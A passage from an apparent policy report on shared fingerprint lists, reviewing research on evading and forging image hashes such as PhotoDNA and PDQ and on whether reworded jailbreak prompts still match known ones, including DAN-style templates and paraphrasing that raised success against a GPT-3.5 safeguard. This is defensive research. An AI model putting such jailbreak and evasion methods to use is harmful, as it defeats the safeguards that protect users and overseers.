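This is a very low error rate, but the moderators worked fast. They made more than a million judgements in eight weeks and spent 40% to 65% of their working time viewing material. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is roughly four to six seconds per judgement, videos included. A moderator could easily spot a holiday photograph in that time, but might struggle to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. NCMEC staff also trained the moderators, who worked at NCMEC's site, though Concentrix reports that NCMEC gave them no direction once the audit had begun.

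The audit tested whether the files on the list belonged there, but not whether matching software would mistake an innocent picture for one of them.

### Correcting the other lists

GIFCT gives no comparable error rate for its database. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but at the end of 2025 only about 2% of fingerprints had any such feedback, the same share as a year earlier. Nearly all of the feedback was favourable, which is mildly reassuring, but members choose which entries to comment on, so those entries aren't a random sample.

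Contributors sometimes delete their own entries after a review, which is why the total fell slightly in 2024. They may also delete an entry because privacy law required them to discard the original file. If they keep such an entry, nobody can check it again. An audit like NCMEC's would be much harder to organise for this list because the surviving originals are spread among the contributing companies. START, a research group at the University of Maryland, recommended ways to make the list more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to adopt recommendations during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

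Lantern's members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 24,905 fingerprints. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Companies deleted some signals because of limits on how long they may keep data, and others because of the rules on what they may share. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date of a deletion and the type of signal, so it can't work out how many were mistakes. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, recommended a thorough quality-control process and asked the Tech Coalition to look into outside audits and access for trusted researchers.

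The operators of a jailbreak list could avoid some of these problems with little effort by recording a reason for every deletion and having reviewers recheck a random sample of entries each year. They could then publish an error rate without waiting for members to offer their opinions.

### Content that speaks for itself, and content that doesn't

Concentrix could calculate an error rate because a reviewer can usually tell from an abuse image alone whether it belongs on the list, whatever the sender's motive. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that sharing such an image is illegal in the United States even for someone who passes it on in outrage. The IWF reports that material meeting Interpol's baseline standard is illegal in all 196 member countries.

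The lists still have different criteria for some images, so the same picture could be an error on one and a valid entry on another. The five cartoons on NCMEC's list did not meet the American test, but the IWF's list includes 8,988 items of "prohibited imagery", a category in British law that covers drawings and cartoons.

Context can also affect what happens after a match. Developers sometimes produce abuse images when they test image-generating models for weaknesses. The Tech Coalition's members have designed a separate form for reporting these images to NCMEC. The form explains that the image came from a test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. Without that explanation, investigators could waste time looking for an offender.

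Whether terrorist material breaks a law or a platform's rules often depends on context, according to Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps its own list. A clip of an attack may be propaganda on one account and evidence or news on another. A perceptual hash matches the clip in both cases because it doesn't reflect the caption or who posted it.

GIFCT's criteria depend partly on facts outside the image or video, such as who made it. Footage of a killing can qualify if an extremist group made it, but similar footage from a national army doesn't. The criteria have also changed. The list originally covered images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and GIFCT added attackers' manifestos only after a review (GIFCT, 2021). Two reviewers applying different versions of the rules could therefore disagree about a manifesto without either making a mistake.

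These choices affect whose speech gets removed. An article in Just Security argues that sanctions lists often reflect political decisions, and that lists aimed at al-Qaeda, the Taliban and ISIS make wrongful removals more likely for Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. It quotes a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against ISIS could also catch Arabic-language broadcasters. GIFCT acknowledges a bias towards Islamist extremism in the wider counterterrorism field and cites it as one reason for broadening its criteria.

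### Which of the two a jailbreak resembles

A jailbreak prompt is closer to terrorist material than to abuse images, because a match shows that someone used a known prompt but gives little indication of why. An attacker may send the prompt to get help with a weapon, but a company's own tester may send the same text to see whether a safeguard works. A student may be repeating a published experiment, or a journalist may be checking whether a reported weakness still exists. Researchers publish jailbreaks, and 0DIN and PromptIntel distribute them so that people can study and test them.

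The context of a prompt may also be harder to see than the context of a video. A moderator looking at an attack clip can read the caption and the account's other posts, but a company that supplies a model to other businesses may receive a prompt with no explanation, from an app whose users it doesn't know. A prompt can also be less harmful than it looks, because somebody may put a harmless request inside a jailbreak template to see what the model does.

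Reviewers can test a jailbreak, unlike propaganda, by running the prompt several times to see whether the model gives the forbidden help. But the result applies only to that model at that time. The next update may stop the jailbreak from working, whereas an abuse image remains one indefinitely. A jailbreak list would therefore need to record which models each prompt worked on and when, and an auditor would need a rule for whether an entry that no longer works counts as an error.

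Listing only the worst cases can reduce disputes. GIFCT limits its list to severe material that its members broadly agree on. The Frontier Model Forum's narrow agreement could have a similar effect, since reviewers are more likely to agree about instructions for a chemical weapon than about milder harms.

Lantern already circulates some prompts. Its 2025 total includes 32,729 "keywords and generative AI prompts", which the Tech Coalition counts together. These concern child exploitation, so a company may be able to object to the request itself, whether or not it contains a trick for getting round a refusal. A general-purpose jailbreak template can contain any request, so the trick may be the only part that matches a shared entry.

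Automatic penalties are therefore riskier for jailbreaks than for abuse images. A company that closed the account or called the police after every match would punish some of the people who find new jailbreaks for the list.

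## How have image fingerprints fared under attack?

Researchers have beaten all the main image fingerprints, by altering pictures so they no longer match and by making unrelated pictures match. They disagree about how much effort this takes and how badly it damages the picture. They used ordinary photographs in place of abuse images and ran the fingerprint software on their own machines. Their success rates therefore measure how well the attacks work against the fingerprint functions alone, without the human review and other safeguards around them.

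Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009. It is NCMEC's main tool for recognising abuse images, and more than 150 organisations use it, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026). Each PhotoDNA fingerprint stores 144 numbers in 1,152 bits, and software usually compares two fingerprints by the differences between those numbers instead of counting the bits that differ.

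Meta released PDQ, which produces 256-bit fingerprints, in 2019 and published its source code. Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, uses a neural network to produce 96-bit fingerprints. Apple planned to run it on people's devices to check photos bound for its iCloud storage service, but withdrew the plan after strong criticism. NeuralHash remains on Apple devices, and the company hasn't said what it does there.

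### Altering a picture until it no longer matches

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five fingerprinting functions: PDQ, two versions of an older function called pHash, and the simpler aHash and dHash. Their attacker didn't know how a function worked but could compute fingerprints for any number of pictures. In each of ten runs, they attacked 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a research collection of photographs. The attack failed on only one picture, in one run against aHash.

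Most pictures took a few hundred rounds of adjustment, each with 800 fingerprint computations, or a few hundred thousand in all. A company would probably notice that many requests to its server, but it can't see computations run on a home computer.

Jain and colleagues measured the typical change to a pixel on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full range from black to white). At the loosest threshold they tried, 73% of pictures evaded PDQ with a change of 0.1 or less, which they describe as imperceptible. PDQ seemed to require more noticeable changes than the other four.

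Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the NeuralHash network from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. They changed the fingerprints of all 10,000 test pictures, in about five steps each, with almost no visible effect. Changing a single bit counted as a success, though that wouldn't fool a system that tolerates small differences. But when they required half the bits to change, they still succeeded every time. The altered pictures scored 0.96 on average on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

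They also tried edits that anyone can make with an image editor. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of NeuralHash's bits, but some equally simple edits changed more than a quarter of them. People with no technical knowledge could therefore evade a NeuralHash list, perhaps without meaning to.

In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested PhotoDNA as well as PDQ, pHash and NeuralHash. For each function, they altered 50 ImageNet pictures and evaded a match every time. They used NeuralHash's internal workings, but only the fingerprints for the other three, and assumed the attacker knew the matching threshold. NeuralHash took the fewest rounds per picture, 19 on average, and PhotoDNA the most, 138. They ran the NeuralHash attack on a high-end graphics card and the others on ordinary desktop processors. The pictures kept their content, though evading PDQ again required the largest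 changes.

An altered picture could still match some other entry by accident. Zhang and colleagues tested this with lists of up to 50,000 pictures, using tighter thresholds than in the main test, and found that very few altered pictures matched another entry.

### Why a longer list or a looser threshold doesn't solve this

One response is to add each altered copy to the list once somebody finds it. Jain and colleagues designed their attack with this defense in mind. They could produce many altered copies with very different fingerprints from a single picture, so an entry for one copy might not catch the next. They conclude that adding copies would be ineffective, and every extra entry would add false matches.

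A looser threshold forces the attacker to make larger changes, but it also flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated how many pictures PDQ would wrongly flag each day on WhatsApp, based on the service's 2017 traffic of 4.5 billion pictures a day and a list of 100,000 entries.

| PDQ threshold, in bits out of 256 | Pictures wrongly flagged per day |
|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million |
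| 85 | About 130 million |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion |

The attack still worked at 90 bits. At that threshold, PDQ would flag more than a third of all innocent pictures, because the system compares each picture with 100,000 entries and the chance of matching any particular entry is about four in a million.

### The case that these fingerprints are robust

Madden and colleagues disputed this research in 2024, arguing that it gave attackers unrealistic freedom and that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are notably robust under practical limits. They allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture and a pixel change below 0.1, and counted an evasion as successful only if more than 30% of the fingerprint's bits changed. They tried several versions of the attack on 100 ImageNet pictures, with access only to the fingerprints. They also tested a defense in which the matching system randomly flips 10% of a fingerprint's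 bits.

| Function | Highest evasion rate | Highest rate with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 27% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 2% |
| PDQ | 1% | 0% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. PhotoDNA is the most important of the three for abuse images, and their best attack beat it nine times out of ten. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) reported in *Squint Hard Enough* that they had needed about 30,000 queries and twice as much visible change to reach 90%. The defense's random flips do help, but they also push genuine copies away from their database entries, so a company might have to loosen its threshold to keep catching them.

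The studies disagree about PDQ mainly because they allowed different numbers of attempts. Jain and colleagues allowed up to eight million fingerprint computations per picture. They evaded PDQ with 73% of pictures within the same limit on visible change, even though they required slightly more of the bits to change.

A limit of 5,000 queries makes sense if the attacker has to send every attempt to a company that can count them, but less sense if the attacker has a copy of the function. Madden and colleagues justify their choice by saying that these functions are proprietary, but Meta has published PDQ's code, researchers have extracted NeuralHash from Apple's devices, and a leaked program that computes PhotoDNA fingerprints has been available since 2021. They also acknowledge that slow software restricted how many queries they could run, so the limit partly reflects their own tools.

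Their definitions of success also make the functions look stronger than they would be in use. An evasion has to change more than 30% of the bits, while a forced match has to come within 10%. A real system has one threshold, so it couldn't have the benefit of both limits. If it counts differences of up to 10% as a match, an attacker can evade it by changing 11% of the bits, and if it allows up to 30%, a forced match only has to come within 30%.

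Zhang and colleagues achieved a perfect evasion rate a year later, but they set no comparable limits on queries or visible damage, so their result didn't settle the dispute. Attackers with their own copy of PDQ or NeuralHash can evade it, but in the one study that allowed only a few thousand tries, attackers mostly failed. The operators of a jailbreak list can limit attackers in the same way by keeping the matching function on their own servers and watching for people who submit one variation after another.

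### Making an innocent picture match

Forcing a match should be harder than evading one, because the attacker has to reach one particular fingerprint rather than any fingerprint far enough from the original. The attacker needs the listed fingerprint but not the picture it came from. List operators keep their fingerprints confidential, but anyone who has a listed picture and a copy of the fingerprinting function can compute that picture's fingerprint.

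| Study | Function | What the attacker could see | Test size | Forced matches | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | Everything | 10,000 pictures | 91% | 1,190 steps on average |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Fingerprints | 30 pairs | 57–90% | Up to 20,000 rounds, about 4 hours |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | Fingerprints | 30 pairs | 100% | Up to 7,000 rounds |
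| Zhang and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Fingerprints | 50 pairs | 100% | About 500 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | PDQ | Fingerprints | 50 pairs | 100% | About 60 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuralHash | Everything | 50 pairs | 92–98% | About 400–760 rounds |
| Madden and colleagues | All three | Fingerprints | 100 pictures | 0% | Up to 5,000 queries |

Struppek and colleagues made their task easier by aiming each picture at the closest of 20,580 fingerprints, as an attacker with a large list could, but harder by requiring all 96 bits to match. Their altered pictures often had patches of colour, some conspicuous but many hardly noticeable.

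Forced matches looked much worse on PDQ than on PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues converted the changes that Prokos and colleagues made to the pixel scale described earlier, and got 0.19 for PhotoDNA and 0.42 for PDQ. Prokos and colleagues could also match PDQ codes exactly, but only by adding what they call "significant visual noise". Such visible damage is a problem for an attacker who wants a victim to save or forward the picture without suspicion, but not for one who only wants to flood reviewers with false alarms.

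Zhang and colleagues' perfect score against PhotoDNA isn't directly comparable with the lower score from Prokos and colleagues, because the two groups set very different thresholds. Prokos and colleagues found that the smallest distance between any two of 157 different pictures was 1,809, while Zhang and colleagues later found 3,855 for the same set. It is unclear why the measurements disagree so much. Zhang's looser threshold makes a forced match easier and an evasion harder, so the perfect rate of forced matches is less impressive than it looks and the perfect rate of evasion is more impressive.

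Attackers are also learning to do this with fewer queries. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, used a language model to help improve attack programs that had access only to the fingerprints. On 30 pairs of ImageNet pictures, the resulting programs did at least as well as earlier black-box attacks, with substantially fewer queries and less damage to the pictures. On a score combining success, queries and damage, the best programs improved on the best starting program by 41% for NeuralHash and 38% for PDQ, but by only 8% for PhotoDNA. If this continues, a company that relies on limiting queries will have to keep lowering its limit.

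Apple had planned for forged matches. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Apple would have kept the list of fingerprints secret, checked each match with a second perceptual hash, and sent a match to a human reviewer only if it passed that check. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple's engineers have also said an account would need roughly 30 matching images before anyone looked at it. A second hash is easy to add to any list, and it makes forgery harder because a forged item has to match both hashes and the attacker may not have a copy of the second function. It doesn't help against evasion, because it can only remove matches that the first hash has found.

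### Matches that nobody forced

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied how often different, unaltered pictures have the same fingerprint by accident. They computed fingerprints for a large collection of pictures and looked for matches. This method doesn't require knowing how the fingerprinting function is designed.

How soon a match should appear follows from the "birthday" calculation, named after the puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The answer is only 23, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any pair will do. Suppose a function gives every picture a random code of $n$ bits. Two pictures then have the same code with probability $2^{-n}$. A collection of $N$ pictures contains about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is

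$$\frac{N^2}{2} \times 2^{-n} = \frac{N^2}{2^{\,n+1}}.$$

This reaches 1 when $N$ is about $2^{(n+1)/2}$, which people usually round to $2^{n/2}$. For NeuralHash's 96 bits, that is $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion pictures.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested 202,599 celebrity portraits and found 24 that shared a fingerprint with a different-looking picture. The first match between two different faces came after about $2^{16}$ pictures, or roughly 70,000. They found no false matches in an equally large collection of pictures without people.

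The calculation fails for faces because it assumes that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of the others. Both assumptions hold fairly well for the pictures without people, but portraits have much in common, and 30 of the 96 bits leaned clearly towards one value. That imbalance alone would lower the expected number only to about $2^{43.5}$. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from bits that tend to change together. For these portraits, NeuralHash produced as many false matches as a random code of about 31 bits would. Blurring the portraits made false matches more common, and among heavily blurred ones the first appeared after about 3,100 pictures.

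The weakness could affect any fingerprint on a list whose entries resemble one another. The list's operators would underestimate false matches if they tested only on random harmless items, so they would also need to test on harmless items that look like the entries.

### The claim of one error in 50 billion

PhotoDNA doesn't require identical codes for a match, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for close ones. Microsoft hasn't published PhotoDNA's threshold or its measure of distance, so they used two thresholds from earlier research, 150 and 175. (These are straight-line distances, so they are much smaller than the thresholds in the thousands used by Prokos and Zhang.) They found one false match among the 202,599 portraits at the threshold of 150, and 32 at 175.

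Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared this with a figure that has influenced European policy. In 2023 the European Commission reported to the European Parliament and Council that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". The pair traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which doesn't explain where it came from. The same number appears in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true error rate is many orders of magnitude higher.

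Whether that is right depends on what the official figure counts. The 202,599 portraits form about 20.5 billion pairs, so one false match is a rate of one in 20.5 billion comparisons. That isn't far from the official figure, and a single event is too few to distinguish the two. At the looser threshold, the rate is one in about 640 million.

But the 2008 requirement concerns the chance of misclassifying an image, and a platform compares each image with every entry on its list. At one error in 20.5 billion comparisons, a list of 10 million entries would wrongly flag about one portrait in 2,000. Even at one error in 50 billion, it would wrongly flag one in 5,000. The official figure may be roughly correct as a rate per comparison, but it is far too low as the chance that an innocent picture gets flagged.

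These estimates also assume that both the list and the users' pictures consist of faces like those in the test, mostly celebrities looking straight at the camera. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that real abuse material may produce fewer errors. They asked organisations with access to such material to help with a test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

PhotoDNA also missed 24% of the similar pictures it should have matched when the threshold was 150, and 18% when it was 175. The 2008 requirements allowed at most 1%. This part of the test is somewhat harsh, because the similar pictures included separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which a function built to find copies could reasonably treat as different.

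Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. They describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive. They say that the PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version in use, and that PhotoDNA is continually updated, partly to reduce false positives.

### The end of PhotoDNA's secrecy

For most of its history, PhotoDNA had some protection from attacks because outsiders didn't know how it worked. Organisations had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get the software, as Prokos and colleagues explain, and Microsoft's cloud version strictly limited access to the algorithm, the lists and even the results of scans. In 2021 somebody posted a program online that appeared to compute PhotoDNA fingerprints. Prokos, Zhang and Leblanc-Albarel all used leaked code of this kind, which let them compute the fingerprint of any picture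 but not see how it was calculated.

In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published that mathematics in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. They call their reconstruction "Alleged PhotoDNA" because Microsoft has never released the original for comparison, but the reconstruction's fingerprints were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large collection of test images. The design has several weaknesses that make it far easier to attack.

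Deryck and colleagues, who had full knowledge of the PhotoDNA function, could evade or force a match at or close to 100% of the time. They tested the attacks on a large and varied set of images, against both the real PhotoDNA and their reconstruction of it. Each attack took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop, whereas Prokos and colleagues had needed hours to force one match and had failed in many of their attempts. The altered pictures that evaded PhotoDNA looked the same as the originals to a human viewer. Deryck and colleagues could also recover rough shapes from a fingerprint, which Microsoft had said was impossible.

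They could also match PhotoDNA's code for the target exactly, whereas earlier researchers had usually only come close. A company can defend against near matches by tightening its threshold, but will then miss more genuine copies. No threshold can separate two identical codes. Forged pictures look better when the attacker settles for a near match, so a strict threshold still makes forgeries somewhat easier to see.

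This leaves little of the argument that PhotoDNA is robust. Madden and colleagues had considered only black-box attackers because they assumed that attackers would not get hold of the design. Deryck and colleagues call PhotoDNA "unreliable for the detection of illicit content" and write that it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them a forged picture. Calling it unreliable seems too broad, because PhotoDNA still recognises copies that nobody has deliberately altered, and platforms find a great many of those. Whether a forged picture can easily incriminate someone depends on whether a human reviewer checks the match. The risk is greater in systems that act without a reviewer, or that scan private messages on people's own devices, where even a false alarm may expose an innocent message.

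Deryck and colleagues told Microsoft about the attacks before publishing. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of them work on the version now in use, according to CyberInsider, a security news site, but the details remain private for safety reasons.

Secrecy gave the operators of abuse-image lists some time. Twelve years passed between PhotoDNA's release and the leak, and another five before anyone published the mathematics, though someone may have worked it out earlier and kept quiet. But secrecy also kept independent researchers from properly checking the claim of one error in 50 billion while governments were relying on it.

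PDQ's history suggests that the secrecy wasn't needed to resist attacks. Anyone has been able to study PDQ since 2019, and its specification warns that it isn't meant to withstand attackers. Yet it did at least as well as PhotoDNA in the comparisons above. Researchers could beat both, but generally had to damage a picture more to beat PDQ.

A secret design is also hard to replace once it leaks. If Microsoft replaced PhotoDNA with a different function, every organisation using it would need new fingerprints computed from the original images, which most of them have never held. Companies that share full jailbreak prompts could recompute their fingerprints from the prompts.

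## Will a reworded jailbreak or harmful output still match?

Copies and light edits of a listed jailbreak usually still match if the system doesn't require identical wording. Thorough rewrites often escape, and loosening the match threshold to catch more of them also flags more harmless prompts. A company can find rewritten outputs quite reliably in its own records, but a list shared between companies contains much less to search.

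### Why text gives attackers more room

An altered abuse image has to look much like the original, but a jailbreak only has to work on a language model, which can read many languages, computer code and some kinds of encoded text. So an attacker can change the wording, language and format at once, and a person comparing the old prompt with the new one might see no connection.

An attacker can therefore reword a jailbreak as much as they like, provided the model still gives the forbidden help, and can check that by sending the prompt. This leaves defenders without the natural limit they have when matching images, where a company can choose a threshold knowing that an attacker who goes far beyond it will probably ruin the picture.

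Many attackers don't rewrite anything, though. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, which gets round the model's refusal, and a payload, which is the harmful request. The exploit is often a reusable template, and someone who copies it may change only the payload.

### What each kind of fingerprint catches

The table compares a harmless sentence with two paraphrases and a sentence that means the opposite. The last column gives the proportion of distinct pairs of neighbouring words that each version shares with the original, which is roughly what a fuzzy text hash estimates.

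| Version | Sentence | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Please water the plants in the kitchen before you leave on Friday. | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Light paraphrase | Please water the plants in the kitchen before you go on Friday. | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Thorough paraphrase | Before setting off on Friday, give the kitchen plants a drink. | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Opposite | Please don't water the plants in the kitchen before you leave on Friday. | 10 of 13 (77%) |

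An exact-string search finds only the original. A fuzzy hash that requires 60% overlap also finds the light paraphrase, but it misses the thorough one and wrongly matches the sentence with the opposite meaning. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch the thorough paraphrase, but also many unrelated sentences that share a phrase or two.

Embeddings should do better because they reflect meaning, but wording also has a large effect on them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing. One system in live use was supposed to raise an alarm whenever a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction, but it missed all 56 such changes that Frias tried. One of them changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients into an instruction to administer it. The two versions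 had a similarity of 0.96, and the alarm would have gone off only below 0.60. Faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, and the altered instructions between 0.83 and almost 1, so no other threshold would have worked well either.

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals with full restatements, the restatement moved the embedding further in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of between 2.6 and 10.3. The difference disappeared or reversed once the pairs had equal overlap in wording, and the best two of nine embedding set-ups could then tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well. The tests were small, with ten pairs per condition, and none involved jailbreaks. But they suggest that an attacker who completely rewords a prompt will lower its similarity score even if the meaning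 stays the same. A sentence that warns against a jailbreak in the jailbreak's own words could score higher than a disguised version of the attack.

### How often attackers reuse known prompts

If attackers mostly paste old prompts, a list that misses every reworded prompt could still be useful. In the best-known study of this, *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts for a project called JailbreakHub. People had shared the prompts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. The collection included 1,405 jailbreaks, most of them labelled as such by the people who shared them.

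To find copies, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one jailbreak into another. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5 on a similarity scale based on this count, and an algorithm sorted the linked prompts into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 larger groups averaged seven sources and 208 days. The oldest of the large groups grew out of DAN, a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules. It appeared on one Reddit forum in January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. People stopped spreading these prompts after October, possibly because companies had patched against them.

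A list built in 2023 from the larger groups would have had months to catch copies. It would have worked less well against people who kept their prompts to themselves. One group's prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and its members had asked each other not to post them publicly. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. The most active one refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

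These figures describe what people posted, not what they sent to a model. Piet and colleagues tried to reconstruct daily use during 2023. They took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and assumed that people chose those that were popular or rising fast. The 3,000 prompts they generated this way use each template about 39 times on average. Much of that repetition comes from assuming that people pick from a public list, so it isn't evidence that they did.

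Piet and colleagues combined these prompts with about 900 from JailbreakHub and trained a classifier on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so new templates evidently resembled the old ones enough for most to remain recognisable. The same approach failed against software-generated prompts. Even a version that the researchers kept retraining caught only 10% of the successful prompts from one automated attack method and 14% from another, both absent from its training data.

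The same researchers roughly estimated how common jailbreaks are by searching a sample of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.27%. They checked by hand only the 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model, so they may have missed some. WildChat's logs also come from an open, unfiltered service, which may attract more jailbreakers than an ordinary product.

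There is more public evidence from after 2023 on whether old prompts still work than on how often people send them. In tests on small open models, Jaiswal and colleagues found that DAN-style prompts from Reddit still succeeded 27% of the time. Prompts from another Reddit forum never succeeded, while those from the most effective source succeeded half the time. Companies with leading models have presumably blocked most of these prompts. So people who paste old prompts probably succeed mainly on weaker models, many of which run on private computers where no company could check prompts against a shared database.

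Traffic from the large providers would give the most direct evidence, but Piet and colleagues point out that privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from using it.

### Matching a template with a new request inside

Matching the whole prompt exactly fails even when people copy a jailbreak template perfectly, because their requests differ. Nearly all the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected came without a request, and the researchers added a different one to each. A cryptographic hash of the full prompt would find almost no repeats in their data, even though the same 76 templates recur constantly.

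A fuzzy hash copes with this much better. The average jailbreak in JailbreakHub is 555 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), or roughly 400 words. Suppose two people add different 15-word requests to the end of the same 400-word template, and no word pair occurs twice. The template contributes 399 shared pairs, and each request adds 15 pairs of its own, so the overlap is

$$\frac{399}{399 + 15 + 15} \approx 93\%.$$

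That match is easy to detect and takes far less computation than running a language model. Short templates are harder to match. With a 20-word template and the same 15-word requests, the overlap falls to 19 of 49 pairs, or 39%.

A company could also remove the request from a prompt before computing a fingerprint. Piet and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to separate templates from requests, and it did so correctly 95% of the time. They did this only for prompts that had already produced a harmful-looking answer, because the rest of their procedure was too expensive to run on every prompt.

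### Rewording against a real safeguard

In November 2023, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-3.5 that stopped most of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub. Shen and colleagues reported that prompts from the large groups had succeeded 67% of the time on the June version but only 10% on the new one. The new version refused the old templates even when the request inside was to add 1 and 1. This suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the templates themselves, though the company hadn't announced one and might instead have trained the model to refuse them.

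Shen and colleagues then reworded the prompts automatically, without knowing how the safeguard worked. An attacker could do the same with access only to the model's answers. Rewording raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The most effective prompt's success rate rose from 48% to 52% with 1% of its words changed, to 78% with 5% changed, and to 86% with 10% changed. On average, the researchers needed fewer than ten rewrites to do better than the original prompt, and fewer than four for the most effective prompts.

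The model is old and the safeguard is a guess, but the experiment is useful because it measured both things an attacker needs. The rewritten prompts got past the safeguard and still worked as jailbreaks. Some of the changes were small enough that a fuzzy hash would still match. If an attacker changes 40 scattered words in a 400-word prompt, each change breaks two pairs of adjacent words, and about 67% of the distinct pairs across the two versions appear in both. OpenAI's safeguard seems to have been more sensitive to small changes than a comparison of word pairs would be.

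A safeguard based on popular prompts can also miss obscure ones. Three jailbreaks from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, without any rewording.

### Searching for known attacks by meaning

Embeddings are the obvious tool for catching heavier rewrites. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of using known attacks to recognise new ones. They took jailbreaks that people had shared online or written to test models, then transformed them with eight published methods, including translation, encoding and fictional framing. They also chose harmless prompts that were hard to tell from attacks. Some only sounded dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, and others put an ordinary request inside a jailbreak template.

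| Defense | Original attacks that succeeded | Transformed attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-pattern rules | 46% | 65% | 9% |
| Filter trained on embeddings | 36% | 45% | 12% |
| Search among embeddings of raw prompts | not given | 22% | 22% |
| Search among summaries, nearest match decides | not given | 35% | 36% |
| Search among summaries, then a model decides | 6% | 6% | 2% |

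The last two rows use a different kind of entry, a language model's summary of the strategy behind each known attack, such as giving the model an amoral character to play. The language model summarises every incoming prompt in the same way, and the system looks for similar summaries. In the full version, the system gives the five closest examples to a language model, which makes the final decision.

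Most of the improvement comes from that final decision. With a similarity threshold alone, the system blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts and still let 35% of the attacks succeed. Ordinary users would trigger far fewer false alarms than this difficult test set did, but the result shows that a threshold is poor at separating an attack from a harmless prompt with the same structure. Shen and colleagues noticed the same problem in JailbreakHub, where the embeddings of most jailbreaks lay close to those of ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character.

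The search itself probably misses more attacks than these success rates suggest, because the target model, Qwen-Plus, may have refused some attacks that the filter let through. The comparison doesn't include the model's results without a defense. The pattern rules and the embedding filter were designed to learn from a few examples, so even some of the original attacks may have been new to them.

In a separate test, two automated methods that repeatedly revise a prompt to make it work both failed against the full system. One of them had succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended open model. However, the system has to run a language model twice for most prompts, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recognise a strategy missing from its database.

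Translation alone weakens matching less, provided the attack follows a familiar template. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compared translated prompts with a store of English attacks, using a similarity threshold of 0.66 that was meant to flag no more than 1% of harmless prompts. On a set of attacks made up mostly of well-known templates, the search caught between 78.5% and 91.9%, depending on the language. On more varied attacks, it missed the majority at similarly strict settings. A multilingual embedding can therefore save a company from listing every template in every language, but the database still needs an entry that resembles the attack.

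For a company that handles a billion prompts a day, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10 million false alarms daily, far too many for automatic blocking. The company could still use such a search to choose which prompts a slower system should check more closely, as Xiang's full version does.

### The claim that embeddings detect paraphrases

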